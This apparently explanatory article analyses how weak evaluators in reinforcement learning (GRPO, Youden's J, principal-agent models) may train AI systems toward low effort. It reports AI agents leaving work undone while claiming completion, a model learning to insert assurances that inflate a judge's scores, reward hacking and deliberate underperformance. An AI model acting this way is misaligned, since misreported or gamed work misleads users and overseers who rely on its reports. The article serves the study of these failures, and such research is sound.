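# Low-effort outputs in AI training when evaluators cannot tell good work from bad

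## How evaluators' scores train a model, and what low effort means

Developers build an AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands for a user) in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Then it responds to many prompts, a person or a program scores the responses, and training makes the kinds that scored well more common. This second stage can favour only qualities that affect the scores, so it does not favour a careful answer over a hasty one that scores just as well. Some researchers suspect that this is why recent models leave parts of large tasks undone and then present the work as finished.

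### One round of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a round of training into four steps. First, the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt. Second, an evaluator (whoever or whatever does the scoring) gives each output a number. Third, the training program compares each number with the group's average. Fourth, it adjusts the policy so that outputs above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

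The comparison with the group has a standard formula in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that most openly published reasoning models now use. For output number i with score r_i, the group-relative advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

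Suppose a prompt asks why a program crashes, and the policy writes four answers. The first correctly traces the fault through the code, the second is a wrong guess stated confidently, and the other two are obviously wrong. If the evaluator passes only the first two, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then reinforces the wrong guess as strongly as the correct answer.

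GRPO also applies that one number to the whole output, so every step gets equal credit, whatever it contributed to the result. *FIPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, contrasts this with an older method that estimates a separate signal for each token (a word or piece of a word). Under GRPO, if an agent skipped a test on the way to a passing output, the skipping becomes more likely, along with everything else the agent did in that run.

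If all four answers had passed, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic evaluators, note that groups with identical scores are common even when the evaluator is correct. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) links the same problem to outputs that are too similar. Careful work therefore becomes more common only if the policy already produces some of it and the evaluator scores it higher than the rest.

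### Where the scores come from

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, distinguish training on human comparisons from training on the results of programmatic checks. In practice developers use several kinds of evaluator, and sometimes more than one at once:

- A human rater reads two or more outputs to the same prompt and marks the better one.
- A reward model is a separate model that learns from many such comparisons to predict which output evaluators would prefer, and gives each new output a number accordingly.
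- An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key.
- A test suite runs the program that the policy wrote and checks its behaviour on chosen inputs.
- A model judge is a language model that reads the output, often next to a reference answer, and returns a verdict.
- A rubric is a list of criteria, which a judge usually grades one at a time before adding up the results.

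In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems with three tests each. The score was the share of tests passed, so a program that passed two of the three got 2/3. An output without a properly marked block of code got −0.25. They point out that a rubric has the same structure, with a written criterion in place of each test. Either way, the score covers only the tests or criteria that someone thought to include.

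Automatic checks that pass or fail an output are called verifiers, a name that can make them sound more reliable than they are. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". A program can pass three tests and still fail on an input they don't cover.

### How well an evaluator separates good from bad

For an evaluator that passes or fails each output, two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that it passes. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes. Youden's index, J, is the first minus the second:

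J = true positive rate − false positive rate

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two evaluators on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. The table applies those rates to 100 hypothetical outputs, 50 good and 50 bad, with counts rounded to whole numbers. The last row shows an evaluator that passes everything.

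| Evaluator | Good outputs passed, of 50 | Bad outputs passed, of 50 | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker | 45 | 0 | 0.90 − 0.00 = 0.90 |
| Model judge | 42 | 17 | 0.84 − 0.34 = 0.50 |
| Passes everything | 50 | 50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

The judge is only slightly worse than the checker at recognising good answers. Most of its loss in J comes from the 17 bad answers it passes, which make up 29% of all the answers it passes. The evaluator in the last row is useless even though it never rejects good work, because a pass from it carries no information.

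J is also a better guide than plain accuracy. If 90 of the 100 outputs were bad, an evaluator that failed all 100 would be right 90% of the time but have a J of 0. A J of 1 means perfect discrimination. A J below 0 means the evaluator passes bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones, which could happen if a rater marks down honest admissions of unfinished work and marks up confident claims of success. Rad and colleagues show that the sign of J strongly affects what the policy learns.

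J depends on what counts as good, and this limitation matters for low effort. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. An answer checker can therefore have a J of 0.9 for correctness and a much lower J for careful reasoning.

The other problem is that J is an average over outputs, so it doesn't show whether the evaluator's errors follow a pattern. If the evaluator errs whenever an output contains a certain phrase or layout, the policy can learn to include it, whereas random errors leave the policy nothing to exploit.

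### Effort, and things that look like effort

Substantive effort is work that raises the real quality of an output, such as reading every file, rerunning a calculation, or testing a repair before reporting it. An output is low-effort when the model put in less substantive effort than it could have. A one-line answer to an easy question is not low-effort, because more work would not have improved it. An agent that opens 11 of 80 files and reports all 80 done has given low effort, even if its report is long.

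Display is anything that raises an output's score without raising its quality, usually padding, attractive formatting or confident claims of completion. Display can increase while substance decreases, so length is a poor measure of effort.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes the combination from a user's point of view. He found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone while claiming to have finished. Its final message often listed at length everything it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and omitted or played down the missing parts. These tended to be the trickier parts, where a reader could not immediately tell whether the work was done.

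The same thing can happen inside a model's reasoning. *D-CORE* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools, applies the term "lazy reasoning" to cases where a model has low accuracy on some kind of problem and goes through extensive, ineffective reflection when it gets one wrong. These are long outputs. The missing element is a step that moves the problem forward, such as breaking it into parts. (Some of this may be plain inability, and the definition does not separate the two.)

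Work that only looks successful can also earn higher scores when the evaluator is a model. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. These raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. The size of this effect depends on the evaluator. The paper also cites tests against another judge in which fixed persuasive text, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons.

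Coding agents have an unusually large opportunity to make their work look better than it is, because they write the account of it themselves. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent tried to repair a database that was missing its tables. It added code and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each began with a comment. The agent would have found the fault if it had restarted the server once before reporting. An evaluator that read only the report would have scored the agent's claim rather than the repair.

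Low effort is separate from false reporting, since an agent can do half the job and tell the user so, or do the whole job and misdescribe how. The two tend to appear together in complaints because half-done work is easy to catch when the agent reports it honestly.

### Telling low effort from inability and from deliberate underperformance

A skipped file looks the same whether the model could not read it, did not bother to, or held back on purpose. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it is useful to ask which change in conditions would get the model to do the missing work.

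Reminders and extra time should make little difference if a model's output is poor because it lacks the ability, but if the cause is low effort, the same model should do better when someone asks for the missing part, splits up the task or supplies a check. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for more detail. In one case, a DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712 on a prompt that called for 1,000. In another, an OpenAI model went only from 269 to 299. Word counts don't show whether the added text was substance or padding, so they are weak evidence that the model had been withholding useful work.

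A stronger test uses tasks that are clearly within the model's ability. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks and confirmed that each task's files fitted within the amount of text the model could take in at once. They then checked the log of each run to see which files the agent had opened, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

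Eleven of the twelve models touched every file in some runs, from 18% of runs for the lowest two of these models to 47% for the highest, which suggests that they could do the work. But the percentages pool five tasks, and a model might finish the easier ones and never the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not touch every file in any of its 40 runs, so it may have been consistently unable to do so. Smyth and colleagues' criterion also avoids guessing about intent, because it checks only whether the file's text entered the agent's working record.

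Greenblatt's experience points the same way, though it is less rigorous evidence. When he asked the agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. Using checklists and a second agent as reviewer got more of the work done, but made runs slower and added some bloat. He finds it hard to say how much of what he sees is due to a lack of ability. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, he attributes many failures on large projects to tasks that require new ideas or very complex methods, and others to models that did not try hard enough or gave up too early.

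Giving a model a way to check its work can be enough to change the result. Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding agent advise users to provide tests or another pass-or-fail signal, because Claude stops when the work looks done and, without a check it can run, can judge only by how the work looks. If the model does the missing work once it has a test, it already had the ability to do it.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers often call sandbagging, means that a model can do the work but does it badly to serve some further end, such as hiding an ability or hindering a project. Asking the model is a poor way to find out whether it is doing this. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes an audit question on whether a model's answers become less complete when it thinks nobody is monitoring it, but starts the model's reply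 with "Yes", so a confession that follows proves little.

Comparing behaviour with and without apparent monitoring is better, but it still does not distinguish low effort from deliberate underperformance, since a model that learned to cut corners where checks are weak would also work harder when it detected a check. A more informative comparison holds the difficulty and the checking constant and varies only what the result is used for. Deliberate underperformance should change with that use, for instance by appearing in a capability test when a high score would bring restrictions on the model, while low effort should stay the same.

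Greenblatt had heard of one case roughly like this, in which an earlier Anthropic model invented bad reasons against a line of safety research. He could not reproduce it in a quick trial with newer models. He guesses that the sloppiness he sees comes from habits that scored well in training, and doubts it is intentional sabotage.

### The causal claim

Why would training produce such habits? The proposed answer is that weak discrimination removes the reward for care, while care keeps its cost.

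A little arithmetic makes this exact. If an output has probability g of being good, the evaluator passes it with probability

false positive rate + J × g

provided that its errors depend only on whether the output is good. Suppose care raises g from 0.5 to 0.9. The gain in expected score is then J × 0.4. With the rule-based checker from the table that is 0.36, with the model judge it is 0.20, and with an evaluator whose J is 0.1 it is only 0.04. Now suppose that care also costs 0.1 in score, say because the developers deduct points for length. Care still pays with the checker and the judge. With the third evaluator the careless output has the higher expected score. Display makes matters worse, because it adds to the score without changing g.

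An evaluator with a J of 0 favors neither careful nor careless work unless extra effort lowers the reward in some way. Greenblatt suggests a length penalty, or the risk that a long run exceeds the space available and fails. Thorough testing can also lower the reward if it turns up a failure that the evaluator would otherwise have missed.

A penalty on effort is therefore a separate cause from weak evaluation, and a high enough penalty would produce hasty work even under a perfect evaluator. With a moderate penalty, low effort should be concentrated in tasks whose output is hard to check. Redwood Research's essay reports it mostly in such tasks, and Greenblatt expects that the main reason is how developers grade them. But these tasks are often very difficult too, so his observations cannot separate the effect of weak grading from that of lack of ability. Separating the two requires an experiment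 that changes only the evaluator and keeps the model, the tasks and the effort penalty the same.

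## What economics says about hidden quality and hidden effort

Economists distinguish two problems people face when they pay for things they cannot properly judge. Hidden quality, or adverse selection, arises when goods differ before the sale and buyers cannot see which are good. Hidden effort, or moral hazard, arises when someone pays for work and cannot see how carefully the worker does it.

Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, model hidden quality and hidden effort together, using a client who hires an AI agent. The hidden quality is the agent's type θ, which stands for its abilities, and the hidden effort is the action a that it chooses. The client sees neither, so the payment can depend only on the value of the finished job, Z(θ, a), which also varies with luck.

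Either problem can make good work disappear, but they do it in different ways, and hidden effort is much the better description of training.

### The market for lemons

The classic model of hidden quality comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which is about used cars. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) The model assumes that owners know how good their own cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Good and bad cars must then sell at the same price.

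Here is his example with rounder numbers. Sellers' values for their items are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every item is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every item should be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their item at p or less will sell. The average item on offer is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. Buyers won't pay p for items worth 0.75p on average, whatever the price, so nothing is sold.

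The collapse can be traced in rounds. If buyers first assume that everything is for sale, they offer 75. Owners who value their items above 75 withdraw, and the remaining items are worth an average of 56.25 to a buyer. When buyers lower their offer to 56.25, more owners withdraw, and the average falls to 42.19. In each round, the owners of the best quarter of the remaining items withdraw.

*Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) models the process as repeated removal of the top of the quality range. It also finds the rate buyers must pay for average quality to keep the market from sinking to its lowest level. In the example, that rate would have to be 2 instead of 1.5.

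Complete collapse also depends on the worst items being worthless. If sellers' values ran from 10 to 100, some items would still sell at a price of 30, because those on offer would be worth 20 on average to their owners and 30 to buyers. Items worth more than 30 to their owners would go unsold.

The problem arises because sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof shows that trade continues if sellers know as little as buyers do. In the example, an owner would then expect an item to be worth 50 and a buyer would expect 75, so both would accept any price in between.

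### Why training is not a lemons market

An evaluator with a J of 0 gives good and bad outputs the same average score, much as a buyer in a lemons market offers the same price for good and bad cars. But training lacks the steps that make a lemons market unravel.

The owner of a good car can keep it when the price is too low, but the policy has to answer every prompt, and the evaluator scores its careful answers along with the rest. Careful answers become rarer only if training lowers their probability, and there is no consistent reason for it to do so when J is 0.

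Buyers in a lemons market offer less as average quality falls, and the lower offers drive out the next-best items. A fixed reward model makes no such adjustment, since it gives the same output the same score throughout training. If its J is 0, its average score stays the same even when quality collapses. GRPO compares each output's score with its group's average score, which need not follow quality. Developers could restore some of the missing feedback by collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model, provided that the raters noticed the decline.

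The lemons model also assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods, but training works whether or not anything inside the policy distinguishes its good outputs from its bad ones.

Akerlof observes that when buyers judge goods by their average quality, the returns for good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers, so each seller has an incentive to supply poor goods. This observation applies to AI training better than his model does, because it concerns what people choose to produce and is therefore close to hidden effort.

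### Choosing among models, data and suppliers

Hidden quality is the right model when someone chooses among things that already exist, such as finished AI models, datasets or firms that supply human ratings. Suppose one rating firm spends ten minutes on each comparison and another spends one. If a developer cannot tell their ratings apart and pays both the same, the careful firm will lose money and leave the market.

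*LLM eBay* (2026) describes the same danger in the sale of fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a seller has trained further for a particular style or task. Sellers know how well that training went, but buyers have no easy way to check. The paper adds that sellers may change a model's description to match a buyer's request instead of improving the model. These predictions come from market theory and don't establish how buyers actually behave.

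Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how buyers behave. Participants worked on three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about the systems, participants delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common.

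Showing participants each system's accuracy, while still hiding the quality of its data, helped them avoid poor systems. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% on average compared with delegating everything.

The experiment by Erlei and colleagues supports the idea that hidden quality leads to bad choices among AI systems. It doesn't test whether the market unravels, because the researchers set the share of poor systems themselves and good suppliers had no chance to leave.

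### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Training is more like employing someone whose care is invisible. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed an employer who sees only an outcome x, which depends partly on the worker's effort a and partly on luck. The worker finds effort unpleasant and dislikes risk. A flat wage gives no reason to work hard, but pay that follows the outcome makes the worker bear the luck as well. The best payment rule s(x) balances the two:

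$$\frac{G'(x - s(x))}{U'(s(x))} = k + m \, \frac{f_a(x, a)}{f(x, a)}$$

The left side compares how much the employer (G′) and the worker (U′) value a little more money. On the right, k and m are constants, with m above zero. The function f gives the probability of each outcome, and f_a is how much that probability changes when effort rises slightly. Pay should therefore be higher after outcomes that effort makes more likely and lower after those it makes less likely.

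If f_a is zero everywhere, the last term vanishes and pay should not be used to reward effort. Holmstrom gives the example of a natural disaster that destroys a crop. Nobody can then tell from the harvest how hard the farm workers worked, so they should not be held responsible for its size.

He also works through the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks. With one set of numbers, an employer who can see the effort asks for an effort of 1 and pays a flat 1/4. An employer who sees only the running time x does best to pay (1/4 + x/2)², but even this contract gets an effort of only 1/2, half as much as when effort is visible.

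His main theorem is that an additional signal can make both parties better off if and only if it reveals something about effort that the outcome does not already show. This holds however noisy the signal is, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use. The theorem does not establish how large the benefit will be.

For training, this distinguishes a poor evaluator from a useless one. In the earlier arithmetic, with an evaluator whose J was 0.1, careful work gained 0.04 and lost 0.1 to the penalty. If a developer tripled the weight on that evaluator's verdict and left the penalty unchanged, the gain would rise to 0.12, and careful work would again be rewarded overall. If J is 0, the gain is zero at any weight.

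The rest of the theory applies less well to AI training. Stronger incentives expose a human worker to more risk, which the employer must pay extra to offset, but a policy is not averse to risk and needs no such compensation. In training, the drawback of a stronger incentive is that it also increases the reward for making work look good. A contract model with only one kind of effort cannot represent this problem because it does not distinguish improving the work from improving its appearance.

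### Effort moves to what the score measures

Most work has several aspects, and evaluators can judge some of them better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

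In their model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the cost depends on all of those choices together. Take two tasks of which the employer can measure only the first, and ignore risk. If both tasks receive some effort, the best reward per unit of the first is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \, \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on the first and second tasks. C₁₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of work on the second task rises with work on the first, and C₂₂ is how quickly it rises with work on the second.

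Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks do not interfere, C₁₂ is zero and the reward should be 1. If the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the reward should be 0.5. If each hour spent on one task leaves an hour less for the other, the ratio is 1 and the employer should pay nothing extra for the task it can measure.

The ratio can also be negative, when work on one task makes the other easier. When a coding agent runs its program to pass the tests, the results also show whether its report is true. Rewarding the agent for passing the tests could then improve its reports, even if nobody grades the reports.

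Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home repair contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can measure lateness but not attention to detail, and the paper assumes that the job is worthless without some attention to detail. If speed and care compete for the same hours, any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. A fixed wage is better, even if the contractor does not mind risk. This result depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the employer asks.

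In training, a score that never varies is the counterpart of a fixed wage, and the policy learns nothing from it. That may be better than a score that measures only part of the work, if earlier training has already made the policy careful. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that heavy training on a narrow evaluator could remove carefulness that lighter training would have preserved.

Computer scientists also use this theory. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) treats an evaluation rule as a contract that people respond to by choosing where to put their effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with using the framework in 2020 to study rewards that leave out part of what people want.

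### A model of effort in AI training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that does not serve the purpose of the score. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has N separate dimensions, where N is at least 2.
2. The evaluator covers only K of them, and K is smaller than N.
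3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite budget of effort, B, to divide among the dimensions.
5. When an agent has several tools, a constant fraction of the possible pairs of tools add quality dimensions of their own.

The developer values dimension i with weight w_i. Effort e_i produces quality g_i(e_i), with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a similar sum with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

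$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1 - \lambda) w_i \quad \text{if the evaluator covers } i$$

$$\tilde{w}_i = (1 - \lambda) w_i \quad \text{if it does not}$$

Here r_i is the reward for dimension i. The alignment gap, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the developer's aims, which the agent has partly absorbed.

If every dimension receives some effort, the best division for the agent satisfies the first-order condition

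$$\tilde{w}_i \, g_i'(e_i) = \mu \quad \text{for every } i$$

with the same μ throughout. The last unit of effort brings the same weighted return wherever it goes, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving it.

Proposition 1 follows. Dimensions that the evaluation doesn't cover have the lowest effective weight relative to their true value. They receive less effort than the developer would want, so the output is worth less in total than the same budget could have produced.

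In a simple example, the developer values two qualities equally, such as passing the tests and handling rare inputs, but the evaluator measures only the first. The alignment gap is 0.8, the reward weight and the budget are both 1, and quality is the square root of effort. The effective weights are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 for the first quality and 0.2 for the second. Because quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, a ratio of 1 to 0.04. It puts about 96% of its effort into the first quality and 4% into the second. This produces a value of √0.96 + √0.04, or about 1.18, compared with √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, for an even split.

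The value falls by only a sixth because the measured quality has some value. Wang and Huang require every dimension to have positive value, which excludes display, but it is easy to add. Suppose the agent can also put effort into display, such as confident claims, which has no value but earns a reward weight of 1 and has an effective weight of 0.8. The effort shares then become about 60% for the measured quality, 2% for the unmeasured one and 38% for display, and the value drops to 0.93.

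### The distortion index

Wang and Huang define a distortion index D_i, the effective weight divided by the true weight, to predict which qualities will be damaged. In the case with two qualities, it is 1 for the measured quality and 0.2 for the other. They propose calculating it before release. Developers would derive r_i from the reward model, ask experts for w_i, and estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

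The ranking is useful when the dimensions are equally valuable and equally hard to improve, but part of the accompanying corollary is wrong. The mistaken part is that an agent will put too little effort into any measured dimension with an index below 1. In the example, lowering the reward weight from 1 to 0.5 gives the measured quality an index of 0.6, yet under the first-order condition the agent still puts 90% of its effort into that quality, far above the ideal 50%. Whether a dimension gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions.

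A reward model takes text as its input, so its gradients measure how the score responds to changes in the text. In practice, someone must still decide which of those changes amount to more careful work.

### A fixed budget cannot explain less work

In the model, the agent's effort budget never shrinks. More effort always improves something and has no downside until the budget runs out, so the agent always uses all of it. The model can therefore explain why effort goes to the wrong place, but not why an agent opens 11 of 80 files and stops with most of its budget unused.

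That requires effort to reduce the agent's payoff, as it does in both older theories. Suppose the agent has no fixed budget of effort, but each unit of effort subtracts 0.71 from its payoff, on the same scale as the weights. With this figure, the ideal effort on each quality is still 0.5. The table compares the two versions, keeping everything else as in the two-quality example.

| Qualities the evaluator measures | Effort on each, fixed budget | Value | Effort on each, costly effort | Value |
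| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Only the first | 0.96 and 0.04 | 1.18 | 0.50 and 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.28 |

When total effort is fixed, effort shifts from the neglected quality to the measured one. Total effort falls by almost half if effort is instead a burden that can be reduced, because the effort taken from the neglected quality is not moved to the measured one.

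In the last row, an agent with a fixed budget and no evaluation divides its effort perfectly, because every weight has shrunk by the same factor and the agent still spends the whole budget. Proposition 1 therefore needs an evaluator that measures at least one quality, a condition that the axioms do not state. When effort lowers the agent's utility, the agent with no evaluation works less than any other in the table.

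*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) offers some evidence on whether real models respond when effort carries a fee. In its game, a model can keep a local reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee k to discover a hidden danger that threatens its partner. In one experiment, a scripted partner ensured that paying always led to team success, which earned a reward of 1. Malenfant varied the fee and the model's share of that reward. Paying was in the model's own interest only if its share was above 0.35 + k.

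OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary closely, never paying just below it and always paying just above it. Anthropic's Fable 5 understood the payoffs equally well but paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying would lose. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3% of those cases. A cost of effort therefore changes some models' behaviour much more than others'. However, Malenfant stated the payoffs in the prompt, so his results describe how already trained models treat a known cost. Habits learned from a weak evaluator during training could differ.

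### Does evaluation coverage vanish as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang argue that evaluation can cover a shrinking share of quality dimensions as an agent gains tools. With T tools, there are T(T − 1)/2 possible pairs. If a fixed fraction of pairs add a quality dimension, such as whether the agent passed the right search result to the right program, the number of dimensions grows roughly with T². If evaluating each dimension has some minimum cost, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the covered share K/N tends to zero.

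The algebra is correct, but the result depends largely on the assumption that the fraction of interacting pairs stays constant as the number of tools (T) grows. If each new tool interacts with only five others, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to T, and a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up.

The limit may also be a long way off. Suppose each tool adds one dimension, 10% of the pairs of tools add one more each, and the developers can evaluate five dimensions per tool. With 10 tools, they can evaluate every dimension. With 100 tools, they can evaluate 500 of 595, or 84%, and with 1,000 tools, about 10%.

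The assumption that each dimension needs a separate evaluation is harder to defend. A test of the finished result can catch mistakes in many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, so K equals 1 however sophisticated the evaluator is. By that count, an evaluator that returned the developer's exact valuation of every output would cover almost nothing, even though an agent that maximised its score would divide its effort perfectly. Their own agent also responds to a single number, a weighted sum. A single score may well miss many qualities, but that depends on whether the score changes when each quality changes, not on how many numbers the evaluator returns.

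The final step, from vanishing coverage to ever worse distortion, fails in the paper's own model. The proof assumes that distortion always rises as coverage falls, and cites Proposition 1, which does not establish this. Extend the example with two qualities to any number of equally valued ones. With half of them measured, the agent achieves 83% of the best possible value. With a fifth measured, it achieves 75%. But with one in a hundred measured it achieves 93%, because nearly all the weights have now shrunk together and the division of effort is close to ideal again. (If the alignment gap is nearer to 1, the recovery begins only at much lower coverage.)

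Adding a cost of effort reverses that result. With the same cost as in the table, the agent achieves 60% of the ideal value when half the qualities are measured, 36% when a fifth are, and 21% when one in a hundred is. The worry about agents with many tools is therefore reasonable if their effort is costly and their evaluators miss most of what matters, but a fixed budget does not support it.

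## What training does mathematically when the evaluator is weak

The economic models assume an agent that chooses the division of effort that benefits it most. A training program instead makes many small changes to a policy, each based on a handful of scored outputs, and the evaluator's error rates determine where those changes lead. Rad and colleagues derive the direction and speed of these changes for GRPO with a pass-or-fail evaluator.

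### The gap between good and bad outputs

Let p be the share of bad outputs among the policy's answers to one prompt, and write TPR and FPR for the evaluator's true and false positive rates. The share of all outputs that pass is then

$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, so q is also the average score, and the standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(q(1 − q)). By the GRPO formula, the average advantages in a large group are therefore

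$$\text{good: } \frac{\text{TPR} - q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma} \qquad \text{bad: } \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

The gap between the two is J/σ.

Suppose half of the outputs are bad. A perfect evaluator produces a gap of 2. With the error rates Gupta and Joshi report on MATH-500, the rule-based checker produces a gap of 1.8 and the model judge a gap of about 1.0. The judge pushes the policy towards correct answers about half as hard as a perfect evaluator would.

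To turn the gap into a prediction, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as choosing among a few recurring ways of answering the prompt, some good and some bad. In the simplest case there is one of each. If the training steps are very small, p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

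- If J is above 0, bad outputs become rarer and eventually die out.
- If J is 0, nothing pushes p either way. It can still drift, because each group contains only a few outputs and chance favours one kind or the other. Larger groups drift less.
- If J is below 0, bad outputs spread until they take over.

The factor p²(1 − p)² is largest when half of the outputs are bad, and it is zero when they are all good or all bad. Training therefore does not change a policy that never produces a good answer to a prompt, even with a perfect evaluator.

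### Does a weak evaluator change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that the policy reaches the same end point with any evaluator whose J is above 0, but takes longer when J is lower. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, so a developer could make up for a poor evaluator by using more computing power.

Doubling underestimates the slowdown in the later part of training. If an evaluator makes both kinds of error 25% of the time (J = 0.5), the equation implies that the policy needs 2.4 times as long as under a perfect evaluator to go from 50% bad outputs to 10%, and 4.9 times as long to go from 50% to 1%. This is because under a perfect evaluator, the scores become nearly identical as bad outputs become rare, so σ shrinks and GRPO magnifies the few differences that remain. Under the noisy evaluator, wrongly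 rejected good outputs keep σ large, which limits this magnification.

The same term explains why training can progress at different speeds under two evaluators with equal J. A lenient evaluator that passes all good outputs and 70% of bad ones has a J of 0.3, as does a strict one that passes 30% of good outputs and no bad ones. When 80% of outputs are bad, the gap is 0.70 for the lenient evaluator and 1.26 for the strict one. When only 10% are bad, the gap is 1.76 for the lenient evaluator and 0.68 for the strict one. Leniency therefore slows training more than strictness does while the policy is still mostly failing, as it often is on hard tasks.

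Rad and colleagues began their runs with a model that failed most problems, and the lenient evaluator did produce the worse result. The early difference in σ explains this better than their formulas for the late stage of training. They connect the result with those formulas, but the formulas favour an evaluator that never rejects good work.

The claim about the end point also depends on how developers train. Many add a KL penalty, which lowers a policy's score as it moves away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a mixture of good and bad outputs, where the push toward higher scores balances the penalty. If the penalty is strong, the improvement over the starting model is proportional to J/σ, so a weaker evaluator leaves the policy permanently worse. A fixed training budget has a similar effect, because a policy that learns more slowly has improved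 less when the budget runs out. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors lower final accuracy in both situations.

Even without such limits, bad outputs may not disappear on any practical timescale. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with real test suites that passed too many wrong programs but still had a J above 0. As the theory predicts, wrong programs that passed did not spread in any of the three model families. Their share fell in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued to twice its original length.

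### Which good method survives

A pass-or-fail evaluator cannot rank one good output above another, but training still changes the mixture of good outputs. Suppose a policy has two methods that always give the right answer, and uses a quick one 70% of the time and a careful one 30% of the time. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a good method's share grows relative to the others if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares, here 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Only the quick method exceeds 0.58, so with any J above 0, it eventually replaces the careful one entirely.

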